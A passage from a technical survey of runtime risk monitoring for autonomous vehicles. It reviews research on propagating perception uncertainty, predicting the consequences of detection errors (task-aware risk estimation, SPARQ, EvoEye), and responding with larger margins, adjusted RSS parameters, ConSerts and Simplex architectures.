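CUBICS counts a missed pedestrian directly in front of the car the same as a distant one who is mostly hidden, so its detection rates are not the success probabilities that a bow-tie diagram needs. The number of situations also grows as quickly as the tables of a Bayesian network, and many situations would have almost no data. If the car mistakes fog for clear weather, it adds the evidence to the wrong count, and a few such mistakes noticeably change an estimate based on 22 people. Herd and colleagues evaluated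 only one component and left combining several for future work, so CUBICS can supply inputs for a risk model but does not yet estimate the risk of a whole vehicle.

### Passing uncertainty from one network to the next

The models so far run beside the driving software. Alternatively, each network can pass its uncertainty to the next, so that the uncertainty reaches the final driving decision. In the time-to-collision (TTC) example, the front car drove at 15 m/s and the TTC was 6 seconds. If perception reports that the front car's speed is between 12 and 18 m/s, the TTC is between 3.75 and 15 seconds. A planner that receives only the middle speed calculates a TTC of 6 seconds, with no indication that it could be as short as 3.75 seconds.

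In *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on a simulated drone that flies through a circle of gates. A perception network compresses each camera image into ten numbers, and a control network converts these into flight commands. To represent uncertainty, the researchers ran the perception network 32 times per image with random parts switched off, and passed each result to five separately trained control networks. The drone followed the average of the resulting 160 predictions.

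The table compares this full version with three versions that represent less of the uncertainty. The researchers moved the gates by random amounts and averaged the number of gates passed across 18 flights at each level of difficulty. The calibration error measures how far the predicted uncertainty is from the actual errors.

| Version | Gates passed, smaller shifts | Gates passed, larger shifts | Calibration error |
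|---|---|---|---|
| Full uncertainty from both stages | 19.8 | 9.2 | 0.0070 |
| Only part of the perception uncertainty, five control networks | 17.7 | 6.0 | 0.0013 |
| One perception sample, five control networks | 17.3 | 4.0 | 0.0014 |
| One perception sample, one control network | 15.2 | 4.4 | 0.0005 |

The full version flew best, although Arnez and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. But its uncertainty estimates were less accurate than those of the other three versions, because the control networks had not been trained on such varied perception results and could not interpret them. This is a serious drawback for a risk model, which needs accurate probabilities even more than good flight performance.

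Averaging the predictions also discards useful information. When two gates were visible, the predictions formed two groups, one for each gate. The average of two good commands can steer the drone between the gates, so the researchers suggest choosing one of the groups instead. The uncertainty values in easy and difficult situations also overlapped, so a simple alarm threshold would cause both false alarms and missed dangers. The researchers proposed feeding the uncertainties and the monitors' outputs into a Bayesian network that estimates the risk, but had not yet built this system.

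In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two combinations of prediction and planning that pass on different amounts of perception uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist. On nuPlan, a planning benchmark for cars with closed-loop simulation, the version that passed on more uncertainty coped better with complex scenarios.

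A car that reacts to every uncertainty will slow down too often. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes weighting uncertainty by its effect on the driving decision. The method generates several plausible versions of the scene, calculates the planning cost in each, and estimates how much the car would gain by knowing which version is true, which the paper calls the expected planning gain.

In an invented example, an object at the roadside has a 10 percent probability of being a pedestrian and is otherwise a post. Slowing down carries a penalty of 5 points. Driving on carries no penalty if the object is a post and a penalty of 100 points if it is a pedestrian, so the expected penalty is 10 points and the car should slow down. If the object were identified with certainty, the car would slow down only for a pedestrian, and the expected penalty would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. Resolving the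 uncertainty therefore reduces the expected penalty by 4.5 points. If the same object stood behind a crash barrier, the car could drive on in either case, and resolving the uncertainty would not reduce the penalty, even though the perception network's output was just as uncertain.

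## How the consequences of a network's error are predicted

The importance of a detection error depends on the path the vehicle plans to take. Suppose a vehicle is driving forward at 52 km/h and its camera network misses a parked car behind it and a slow cyclist ahead. A monitor that scores the network's general trustworthiness treats the two errors alike. But the parked car poses no danger while the vehicle is driving away from it, whereas the vehicle will soon hit the cyclist unless something makes it brake. If the vehicle were about to reverse, missing the parked car would be the dangerous error.

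The Bayesian network for traffic signs could not distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. Other researchers try to predict how a particular error would affect the vehicle's plan, so that the vehicle can ignore errors that would not affect it.

A vehicle cannot predict the consequences of failing to detect a cyclist unless it has separate evidence that the cyclist is there, such as a radar echo, or data on how the driving software typically behaves before a collision.

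### Comparing the perceived scene with a corrected one

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, use separate evidence. They argue that perception fails too often for a vehicle to start a safety manoeuvre every time. In the cyclist's case, their method would work as follows:

1. A perception monitor identifies the failure. For example, the radar detected something ahead, but the software discarded it as a false detection because the camera saw nothing.
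2. A scene generator adds the missing object. Radar measures position and speed but not the type of object, so some versions of the corrected scene contain a cyclist and others a car or a pedestrian.
3. A prediction network generates possible futures for the perceived scene and for the corrected scenes, assuming that the vehicle follows its current plan.
4. A cost function rates how dangerous each future is, for instance by its time to collision (TTC).
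5. The method compares the two sets of costs and raises an alarm if the corrected scenes are much more dangerous.

For the comparison, let *A* be the cost of a future in the perceived scene and *B* the cost of a future in the corrected scenes. The threshold *θ* is the cost that a chosen share *p* of the perceived futures, such as 95 percent, does not exceed. The measure, called relative scenario risk, is

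*R* = *P*(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*)

or the probability that the corrected scene is dangerous given that the perceived one is not. The two sets of futures come from separate simulations, so nobody knows which future in one set belongs with which in the other. Antonante and colleagues therefore use copulas, a statistical tool for describing how two quantities depend on each other, to find the lowest value of *R* that any pairing allows. Leaving sampling error aside, this is 1 − *P*(*B* ≤ *θ*) / *p*, or zero if the result is negative.

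Suppose only 4 percent of the futures with the cyclist stay at or below the threshold. Then *R* is at least 1 − 0.04 / 0.95, or 0.96. If 94 percent of the futures with the parked car behind stay at or below it, the lowest possible value of *R* is 0.01. With an alarm level of 0.9, the vehicle reacts to the cyclist but not to the parked car.

Because *θ* comes from the perceived scene, it adapts to the traffic. If the software has correctly detected another car cutting in, *θ* is already high, so a small error in a distant cyclist's speed raises no alarm. This is sensible because the planner knows about the car.

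The method raises an alarm only if more than about 90 percent of the corrected futures exceed the threshold. If the missed cyclist swerves into the car's path in half of the futures and stays well clear in the other half, the method raises no alarm, even though a 50 percent chance of a collision is far too high to ignore.

Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 scenarios of 20 seconds each, which they built by hand from the nuPlan driving data. The errors they inserted were missed objects, nonexistent "ghost" objects, wrong speeds, sizes and orientations, misread traffic lights and errors in the vehicle's own position. The vehicle collided in 24 scenarios. The counts below were calculated from the published rates, using the best setting of each method.

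| Method | Collisions predicted (of 24) | False alarms (in 76 harmless scenarios) | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aware risk estimation | 22 | 5 | 4.7 s |
| Comparison of collision probabilities | 22 | 57 | 4.3 s |
| Worst-case reachability | 23 | 71 | 7.1 s |

Worst-case reachability assumes that the vehicle and the other road users all steer towards a collision, and raises an alarm if they could cause one. It predicted one more collision than task-aware risk estimation, but it also raised 66 more false alarms. It flagged 71 of the 76 harmless errors, which is too many for a car to react to and remain useful.

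However, the test left out the hardest step, which is working out the corrected scene from sensor data. The researchers took the true scene from the simulator and added a little noise, such as 0.2 m in position. The results therefore show how well the comparison works once something else has diagnosed the failure almost perfectly.

The method's statistical guarantee also fails at the best setting, where *p* is 0.99. The researchers sampled 1,000 futures from each scene and added a margin of about 3.9 percentage points to allow for sampling error at 90 percent confidence. The formula then requires a cost that 102.9 percent of the perceived futures do not exceed, which is impossible, so the guaranteed minimum of *R* is zero and the published rule could never raise an alarm. The software presumably used the highest sampled cost instead, which may work well in practice but carries no guarantee.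 A valid bound at this setting would require about 15,000 samples.

More samples would take time that the vehicle does not have. The calculation took 0.29 seconds on average on a desktop computer, and most of that was spent predicting the futures. A car at 52 km/h travels 4 m in 0.29 seconds.

### SPARQ: learning to score a plan

In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) moved the slow computation to the development phase. Their network, SPARQ, learns from examples how dangerous a plan is when perception has missed something, so the vehicle does not have to simulate possible futures. They call SPARQ a Q-network, the reinforcement learning term for a network that scores an action, in this case a whole plan, in a given situation.

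SPARQ classifies a driving plan as safe, risky or safety-critical. Its inputs are the plan, the perceived scene with its road map and the recent movements of all road users, and the perception monitor's estimate of where a missed road user is and how fast it is moving.

To create the training data, the researchers took recorded traffic from Las Vegas and chose a position for the failure, usually near a real road user. They removed that road user from the scene given to the planner, then scored the resulting plan in the scene with the road user present. Where the chosen position was empty, they left the planner's scene unchanged and added a road user to the scene used for scoring. This gave about 1.5 million examples. They scored each plan against a ranked list of rules, with collision avoidance first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit.

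The ranking affects which recovery plan SPARQ chooses. A separate program generates alternative plans, SPARQ scores them all at once, and the vehicle switches to one that SPARQ classifies as safe. In one example, the vehicle avoided a car that the network had missed by changing lanes to the left, because another car blocked the lane on the right. In a second example, with a car on the left and a kerb on the right, none of the plans was safe. SPARQ selected a risky plan that left the road to get past the missed car, because avoiding a collision ranks above staying on the road.

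On validation data from the same recordings, SPARQ recognised 92 percent of the safety-critical plans, and 72 percent of the plans it classified as safety-critical were classified correctly. The comparison method calculates every position the missed road user could reach and rejects any plan that enters this area. It also recognised 92 percent of the safety-critical plans, but only 35 percent of the plans it rejected were safety-critical, and stopping was often the only plan it accepted.

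SPARQ scores about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds, much faster than task-aware risk estimation. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that the rule-based calculation SPARQ imitates takes only about 50 milliseconds for the same task. Halving the time is useful, but it is much less clear whether this justifies replacing rules that engineers can inspect with a network they cannot.

SPARQ also learned the simplifications in the rule-based scores it was trained on, which assume that other vehicles stay in their lanes and that pedestrians keep moving at their current speed. A plan that passes close to an undetected child at the kerb can therefore count as safe, as it would under TTC.

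The abstract of the conference version, *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), also reports closed-loop tests in two simulators. Adding SPARQ to a planner made driving five times as safe but reduced the planner's performance by 10 percent. When the researchers trained SPARQ entirely in simulation and applied it to the Las Vegas recordings, safety improved by only 10 percent. The two tests may measure safety differently, but such a large difference is a reason for caution about results from simulation alone.

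### Cancelling an alarm is a safety decision

Both methods evaluate a perception monitor's alarms before the vehicle reacts, and their main benefit is cancelling alarms about harmless errors. Developers can limit the damage from a learned risk estimator by only letting it raise the risk rating. A similar restriction would defeat the purpose of a consequence predictor, which must be able to cancel alarms to prevent unnecessary braking. If the monitor correctly reports a missed cyclist and the predictor wrongly classifies the error as harmless, the vehicle is less safe than with the monitor alone.

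The predictor therefore needs at least as much safety integrity as the monitor whose alarms it overrides. This level of integrity is hard to show for either method because both rely on neural networks, one to predict the futures and the other to score the plan.

Both methods also need a list of plausible failures. Task-aware risk estimation can handle any failure for which developers have written a way to correct the scene, while Chakraborty and colleagues trained SPARQ only on missed road users. If the software reports a moving pedestrian as standing still, SPARQ has no input for the correction.

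Even a complete list does not help if no sensor detected the cyclist. Antonante and colleagues assume that at least one part of the perception system is right. When snow hides the cyclist from both camera and radar, the corrected scene is identical to the perceived one, so the estimated extra risk is zero.

SPARQ partly gets around this. Chakraborty and colleagues moved a hypothetical missed road user across an entire scene and mapped where its presence would make the plan safety-critical. The critical positions were close to the car, and those at the edge of the map were harmless. A vehicle could use such a map even when it has detected no failure, for example to decide where a second check by another sensor would be most useful. However, the map shows only where an error would matter, not how likely one is.

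### EvoEye: predicting collisions from the software's signals

The monitor in *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) learns which patterns in the driving software precede a collision, whatever its cause, without using a list of failures.

The monitor was tested with Baidu's Apollo software in the CARLA simulator. At each time step it receives the detected objects, their predicted paths, the vehicle's planned path, and the steering, throttle and braking commands. A small network uses the last ten time steps to score the risk of a collision within the next 3 seconds. It runs in about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

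The training data came from two kinds of simulated traffic. On the motorway, other cars cut in and braked in front of the vehicle (107 drives, 33 with a collision). At a junction without protected turns, they crossed its path (177 drives, 110 with a collision). The test drives were new but came from the same two kinds of traffic.

Cheng and colleagues compared the monitor with TTC, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor for camera images. They set each method's threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5 or 1 percent. The table shows the share of dangerous moments (less than 3 seconds before a collision) that each method recognised.

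| Method | Motorway, 5% false alarms | Motorway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 23.1% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| EvoEye before refinement | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |
| EvoEye after refinement | 53.9% | 22.0% | 77.6% | 55.8% |

EvoEye recognised the largest number of dangerous moments in every column, but the comparison favours it. It was trained on collisions in the same kinds of traffic as the test, while TTC and RSS are not trained at all and SelfOracle only learns what ordinary images look like. RSS also has a different purpose, since most of the distances it classifies as dangerous do not lead to a crash.

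The ranking can also change with the definition of a warning. At the 5 percent setting, when a single alarm counted as a warning, SelfOracle warned of 97 percent of the motorway collisions and the unrefined EvoEye warned of 81 percent. When a warning required ten alarms in a row, SelfOracle fell to 12 percent and EvoEye to 35 percent. EvoEye's alarms are steadier, which helps if the vehicle should brake only when a warning persists.

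The unrefined EvoEye gave an average of 2.3 seconds' warning on the motorway and 2.5 at the junction when three alarms in a row were required. The car from the stopping-distance example needs 1.4 seconds on a dry road and 2.3 on a wet one. The averages cover only the collisions that EvoEye predicted, and the researchers say that a 3-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

With the predicted paths as its only input, Cheng and colleagues' monitor did almost as well at the 5 percent setting as it did with signals from all four modules, and slightly better at 1 percent. This gives limited support to their claim that combining the signals explains part of the result. Most of the advantage over TTC and RSS therefore seems to come from learning what happens before a crash, rather than from information that only planning and control can supply.

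### Refining the monitor in simulation

After the first training, EvoEye searches for situations in which its monitor is wrong:

1. It picks an earlier simulated drive and checks how large the monitor's errors were in that drive and similar ones.
2. If the errors were large or varied a lot, and few similar drives exist yet, it usually changes the drive slightly, for instance by letting a car cut in sooner. Otherwise it usually creates a completely new one.
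3. It simulates the new drive and records whether the vehicle crashes.
4. After every ten new drives, it trains the monitor again on all the data.

Missed collisions and false alarms both count as errors. If the search looked only for crashes, much of the search time would go to crashes the monitor already predicts.

Refining the monitor with 50 new drives raised the share of dangerous moments it recognised on the motorway from 47.0 to 53.9 percent at the 5 percent setting. Adding randomly chosen drives instead raised it to 51.2 percent, so more than half of the improvement came simply from having more data. The unrefined monitor's result had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points across three training runs, which is larger than the whole improvement. At the junction, refinement made little difference.

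The gains were larger on collisions that the first monitor had missed. For these, the targeted search raised the share from 25 to 40 percent on the motorway and from 35 to 47 percent at the junction, while random drives raised it to 29 and 41 percent. Almost any other monitor would look better on cases chosen because one monitor failed on them, so the comparison with random drives is fairer, and the targeted search still did better in it.

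The monitor is refined only during development and does not change while the vehicle drives. This makes it easier to approve, but it can learn only from situations the simulator can produce. Cheng and colleagues used one driving system in two kinds of traffic and call for tests with real driving data.

### End-to-end planners and degraded sensors

Many end-to-end planners still produce detected objects and predicted paths as intermediate results. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RiskMonitor, which uses these results to predict whether the planned path will bring the car within 1 m of another road user in the next 3 seconds.

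Xiong and colleagues trained a separate version of the monitor for each of four planners and tested them on recorded drives. With one false alarm every two minutes, the better of two designs detected between 34 and 54 percent of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71 to 84 percent. They state that these results do not establish that the monitor is ready for use. In closed-loop simulations of dangerous situations, braking in response to the monitor's alarms cut the collision rate of one planner, UniAD, from 63.9 to 23.7 percent. These simulations contain no ordinary traffic, so they do not show how often the monitor would cause needless braking there.

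Between 11 and 21 percent of the collisions on the recorded drives involved an object that the planner had not detected. A simpler version of RiskMonitor, which uses only the planner's internal representations, recognised some of these collisions too, so those representations can contain traces of an object that the planner missed. But at a false alarm rate of 10 percent, it recognised a smaller share of these collisions than of the others.

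The traces also depend on the planner's design. In the master's thesis *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (University of Waterloo, 2026), Delcore tested UniAD and another end-to-end system, ST-P3, under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor light, distorted images and failed cameras. When cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 detected objects that did not exist. A monitor that treats a short object list as a sign of a quiet road would therefore rate UniAD's situation as safe when its cameras had failed.

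Delcore combined the time to an incident, the distance and the severity of an impact into a measure called Total Risk. A predictor then uses the planner's intermediate results to estimate how far Total Risk has moved from its value in normal conditions. Results from the earliest processing stages were the most informative. Predictors trained on severe conditions also worked in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. Developers should therefore collect data from the worst conditions first, although they cannot know whether vehicles will encounter worse ones on the road.

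### The same error under different planners

Pham and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measure directly how perception errors affect decisions. They ask when it is worth running a more expensive version of the perception network, in their case the same detector with a sharper image. They define the decision value of the upgrade for a single image as

*V* = loss of the decision with cheap perception − loss of the decision with expensive perception

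where the loss penalises braking too little, braking without need and changing commands. A positive value means that the upgrade improved the decision.

In two examples, the software detects a bus in the sharper image that it missed in the less sharp one. In one, the bus is in the car's path, and the car rightly slows down. In the other, the bus is beside the path, but the software estimates its position incorrectly and the car brakes hard for no reason. A conventional score counts both detections as improvements in perception.

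Across 850 recorded scenes, the upgrade changed the braking loss in only 2,893 of 34,149 images, and it made the decision worse in 47 percent of those. Across all of Pham and Ho's datasets and driving systems, this share ranged from 34 to 62 percent. Upgrading every image in the 850 scenes had no reliable overall benefit. Upgrading an ideal selection of at most one image in five would have removed 31 percent of the loss, but making that selection requires knowing the outcome in advance. Learned selection methods achieved only part of this reduction, and most lost their advantage once they counted the computing time of the selection itself.

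The value of an upgrade also depended on the driving system. Better detection changed one published planner's safety loss in 45 of 1,440 situations from nuPlan, and another's in only 5. In a separate comparison of two driving systems, the upgrade changed both systems' losses on 79 images, and on 40 of those it helped one system and harmed the other.

These differences limit how far a consequence predictor can be reused with other planners. RiskMonitor uses a planner's internal signals, so a separate version must be trained for each planner. Task-aware risk estimation and SPARQ depend less on the planner because they receive the plan as an input, and Chakraborty and colleagues expect SPARQ to work with any planner once trained. But SPARQ's training examples contain only one planner's plans, and another planner may propose manoeuvres that they do not cover. Updating the planner's software can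 create the same problem.

The vehicle replans many times a second, so each plan is valid only for a moment. It may detect a missed cyclist half a second later and brake in time without any alarm. An error that looks harmless may also lead the vehicle into a lane where its next decision is dangerous. Pham and Ho examined 70 cases in which an upgrade changed the safety loss over the following 8 seconds of closed-loop simulation. The value for the single decision correctly indicated whether the upgrade would help or harm in 57 percent of these cases (confidence interval 41 to 73 percent). Because this interval includes 50 percent, the effect of an error on the current plan may predict its effect on the drive no better than chance.

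## How the vehicle responds to a higher risk estimate

When the risk estimate rises, the vehicle can do anything from leaving a slightly larger gap to stopping altogether. The milder responses disrupt the trip and other traffic less, but they also remove less risk.

| Response | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger margin | Follow a truck at 15 m instead of 10 m | Less room on the road, more fuel in a platoon |
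| Lower speed | Drive at 38 km/h instead of 52 | A longer journey |
| Different manoeuvre | Stay behind a lorry instead of overtaking it | Delay |
| Simpler controller | Replace a learned planner with basic lane following | Less capable driving |
| Stop | Reach a minimal risk condition | The trip ends, perhaps in a live lane |

A 2022 reconfiguration framework, which Patel and Haupt both worked on, assesses risk from on-board sensor data and, when necessary, reconfigures the system or triggers a safety action. Patel later distinguished structural adaptation (changing which components are active), parameter adaptation (changing their settings) and context adaptation (changing the situation itself). *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Haupt, 2025) expresses the risk assessment as explicit safety rules and tests them in simulated motorway scenarios.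 Engineers can check such rules easily, but the rules cover only the situations that somebody has listed.

### Larger margins

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler et al., 2022) describes how a vehicle can convert a network's uncertainty into a safety margin. In its example, a truck follows another at the distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) prescribes, and a network estimates the road friction under the truck in front. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the front truck can then stop faster than the follower expects. Without the network, engineers would have to assume the highest possible friction, 1.1.

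The researchers propose four patterns:

- *Fixed threshold*: the network supplies one friction value and the probability that it is too low. If that probability exceeds a fixed limit, the vehicle uses 1.1 instead.
- *Situation-dependent threshold*: the limit varies. In the example it is one in 100,000 while a human supervises the vehicle and one in a million otherwise.
- *Wider margin*: the network supplies a probability for every possible friction value, and the vehicle uses the lowest value that is safe enough.
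- *Wider margin with a situation-dependent threshold*: the vehicle chooses the margin in the same way, but the limit varies.

Groß and colleagues simulated trucks driving at 60 to 80 km/h, with assumed distributions for the weather and the network's errors. The table shows the average distance the follower had to keep.

| Method | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
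| Uncertainty estimated once, at design time | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Fixed threshold | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Situation-dependent threshold | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Wider margin | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Wider margin, situation-dependent threshold | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best pattern shortened the distance by 29 percent with the fast reaction time and by 13 percent with the slow one. Most of the gain over a fixed threshold came from the wider margin, which lets the vehicle become slightly more cautious instead of immediately assuming the worst case. Varying the threshold saved only about 0.3 m, although human supervision was the only aspect of the situation that affected the threshold.

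This works only if the network is accurate. With normally distributed errors, a limit of one in a million requires a margin of about 4.75 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the vehicle adds about 0.1 to the friction estimate. If it is 0.1, an estimate of 0.9 plus the margin exceeds 1.1, and the vehicle has to assume the worst case again.

The larger difficulty is establishing such small probabilities. Groß and colleagues obtained them by assuming the shape of the error distribution. To demonstrate them with the method used for uncertainty wrappers, developers would need about three million error-free examples for each group of conditions. The assumed weather also adds up to 465 days a year, so the distances are best read as an illustration.

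Situation-dependent thresholds raise a further problem with ISO 26262. The standard does not allow engineers to divide driving into situations so narrow that each seems to justify a lower integrity level. When several estimates are uncertain, giving each a fixed share of the permitted uncertainty leaves some of it unused. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties before applying a limit, but they leave open how to handle errors that depend on one another.

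### Adjusting the RSS parameters

A vehicle can also change the parameters of the RSS formula, as Schneider and colleagues propose. In the earlier two-car example, if evidence indicates that the front car is on a wet road and can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance falls from 51 to 37 m. If a monitor instead reports that perception needs an extra second to confirm objects, the response time rises from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and the safe distance rises to 84 m.

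*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues for such adjustments because driving conditions vary too widely for RSS to work well with fixed values. It supports a Bayesian approach in which the vehicle chooses a more or less cautious "operational posture" to suit the context. It also warns that the environment can make a situation unsafe even if every vehicle has followed the rules, for instance when the front car reaches dry asphalt while the car behind is still on ice.

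*SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting the movements of other road users, uses different RSS parameters for motorways and towns. It infers limits such as maximum braking from how the surrounding vehicles have moved. Inferring limits this way is reasonable for a forecast but risky for setting the following distance, because a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard.

Changing the parameters during a drive also weakens the RSS proof, which holds only if the car starts from a safe distance. If the required distance jumps from 51 to 84 m, a car 60 m behind another becomes too close even though the traffic has not changed. It must brake, and the proof does not cover it until the gap is large enough. A vehicle should therefore shorten its distance only if it could still cope with losing the evidence that justified the shorter distance.

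No choice of parameters removes every danger. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes a car that follows another at the RSS distance until the front car swerves around a broken-down truck at the last moment. In the example above, the following car has about 51 m in which to stop but needs 65 m, because the truck is stationary. To avoid the collision by braking, it would have to anticipate the truck before the front car moves aside.

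Another option is to allow more kinds of evasive action. Under standard RSS, two vehicles are dangerously close only if they are too close both along the road and sideways (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, 2026). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, points to an extension that accepts swerving as well as braking, which makes the safety condition much less strict. The vehicle's perception system must then also establish that the neighbouring lane is free.

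### Lower speed

In the stopping-distance example, if a monitor cuts the trusted detection range from 20 m to 12 m, perhaps because of low sun, the permitted speed on a dry road falls from 52 to about 38 km/h. If the road might also be wet, the limit is 29 km/h.

The car cannot adopt the new speed instantly. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it takes about 2 seconds and 24 m to slow from 52 to 38 km/h. If it recognises a pedestrian 12 m ahead just before it begins to slow, it hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h, even with full braking. A monitor that needs several seconds to react, as SafeML did, keeps the car above the new speed for longer.

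Karyotakis, Murgovski and colleagues developed a speed controller that also accounts for the uncertainty of the vehicle's friction estimate. It requires the car to be able to stop within a given distance at a chosen level of risk. In a hypothetical example, the estimated friction is 0.8, the car must be able to stop within 20 m, and the permitted risk of failing to do so is 1 percent. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, the controller must assume a friction of 0.68 and the car may drive at 48 km/h. If the same estimate has a standard deviation of 0.15, the controller must assume 0.45 and the car may drive at only 41 km/h.

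### Pre-approved responses: ConSerts

A vehicle that calculates a new limit from probabilities has many possible responses, and engineers cannot inspect each one. Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) restrict the choice to a few variants that safety experts approved in advance. Each certificate specifies a guarantee and the conditions under which it holds.

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, wrote ConSerts for a platoon of two trucks. A human drives the lead truck, which reports its speed by radio, and the second truck follows automatically. In Boolean form, the follower's certificate is

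small gap = (radio delay < 300 ms) AND (own speed reliable) AND (leader's speed error ≤ 2 km/h)

medium gap = (radio delay < 300 ms) AND (own speed reliable) AND (leader's speed error ≤ 4 km/h)

If neither condition holds, the trucks may not drive as a platoon. The lead truck has its own certificate for the error in its reported speed:

error ≤ 2 km/h = (wheel-speed measurement healthy) AND (engine-based speed calculation healthy)

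error ≤ 4 km/h = (engine-based speed calculation healthy)

If the wheel-speed measurement fails, the lead truck can guarantee its reported speed only to within the larger error, and the follower changes from the small to the medium gap. The platoon loses some of its fuel saving but does not have to break up. For example, under the RSS formula, if the lead truck reports 80 km/h and brakes at 8 m/s², an error of 2 km/h makes its stopping distance about 1.5 m shorter than expected, and an error of 4 km/h makes it about 3 m shorter.

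ConSerts also let manufacturers certify their vehicles separately. The lead truck's maker only needs to know which guarantees it may request from the follower, not how the follower works. Reich and colleagues make the follower responsible for the whole platoon because only the follower can bring it to a safe state when the radio link fails.

Each condition needs a monitor with the safety integrity that the hazard requires, which for the platoon is ASIL D. Engineers know how to achieve this for a wheel-speed sensor, but it is much harder for a condition such as "the camera network reliably detects pedestrians at 20 m". Someone must also decide how low the uncertainty must be for detection to count as reliable. Schneider and colleagues suggest investigating certificates that calculate with probabilities, though these would lose some of the simplicity that makes ConSerts attractive.

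### Planning with SINADRA's probabilities

A vehicle can also include the probabilities directly in its planning. Jonas Ulmen and colleagues did this in *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023). A model predictive controller (MPC) plans the next few seconds using a model of how the vehicle moves, carries out the first step and then plans again. The stochastic version accepts a plan only if

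*P*(the plan violates a safety constraint) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a probability that the developers choose. SINADRA's Bayesian network supplies the probabilities of what another road user will do, and an emergency braking assistant takes over if a violation occurs anyway.

Suppose *ε* is 5 percent. Near the pedestrian crossing in the earlier example, hard braking had a probability of 20 percent, so the controller must keep enough distance to allow for it. On the empty road, the probability was 2 percent, so the controller may follow more closely and rely on the emergency brake if hard braking does occur.

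Ulmen and colleagues report that the combination made driving less conservative without additional safety violations. They treat the probability that the emergency brake intervenes as a design parameter, which the manufacturer or possibly even the customer could set through a safe interface. A customer who chose less conservative driving would also expose people in the cars behind to more frequent sudden braking.

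The design relies on the emergency brake having enough room to work, but the 30 m gap in the two-car example was too short. The controller therefore needs to keep a minimum gap, however low SINADRA's estimate of the probability of hard braking is. Otherwise, a wrong entry in the Bayesian network could cause both the plan and the emergency brake to fail.

Sometimes the better response is to abandon a manoeuvre. *Dynamic Risk Management for Safely Automating Connected Driving Maneuvers* (2021) examines motorway overtaking assisted by wireless messages between vehicles. Its method estimates during the drive how communication uncertainty affects the risk. The paper reports that this made the overtaking function more useful while keeping the risk acceptable.

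### Handing control to a simpler controller

If the learned planner is judged too unreliable, another controller must take over, because adjusting the planner's settings is not enough. The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one, and a monitor switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with dual controls, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. In the paper's version, the vehicle calculates every position it could soon reach, and the verified controller takes over if this area touches an obstacle or an area that another vehicle could reach.

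Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, applied the idea to lane changes in dense traffic. Their system, Simplex-Drive, has three parts:

- a learned controller, trained by reinforcement learning, for normal driving;
- a safe controller based on velocity obstacles, meaning the speeds and directions that would lead to a collision with another vehicle;
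- a verified mode manager that switches between the two controllers.

Chen and colleagues proved the design correct. In their simulations, it always kept the vehicle safe without reducing control performance, even when the learned controller behaved unsafely. However, the safe controller cannot avoid a car that the perception system has missed.

Perception Simplex addresses missed objects with a separate lidar detector that uses no learning. For this detector, engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for detection to be certain, and derive a safe maximum speed. The drawback is that the system can override the learned software only with a full stop, as Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain. They changed the response as follows:

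1. The safety layer checks the learned layer's plan.
2. If the plan violates a limit, the safety layer passes the limit to the learned layer and requests a new plan.
3. If the new plan satisfies all the limits, the vehicle follows it.
4. Otherwise, the safety layer carries out its own safe action.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe if the checks are sound and a safe action is always available. The proof assumes the same vehicle state for both plans, so replanning must be quick. A car at 52 km/h travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second. Safety standards normally prohibit the safety layer from using the learned lane detector, but here it may do so under conditions that prevent the detector's errors from undermining the guarantee.

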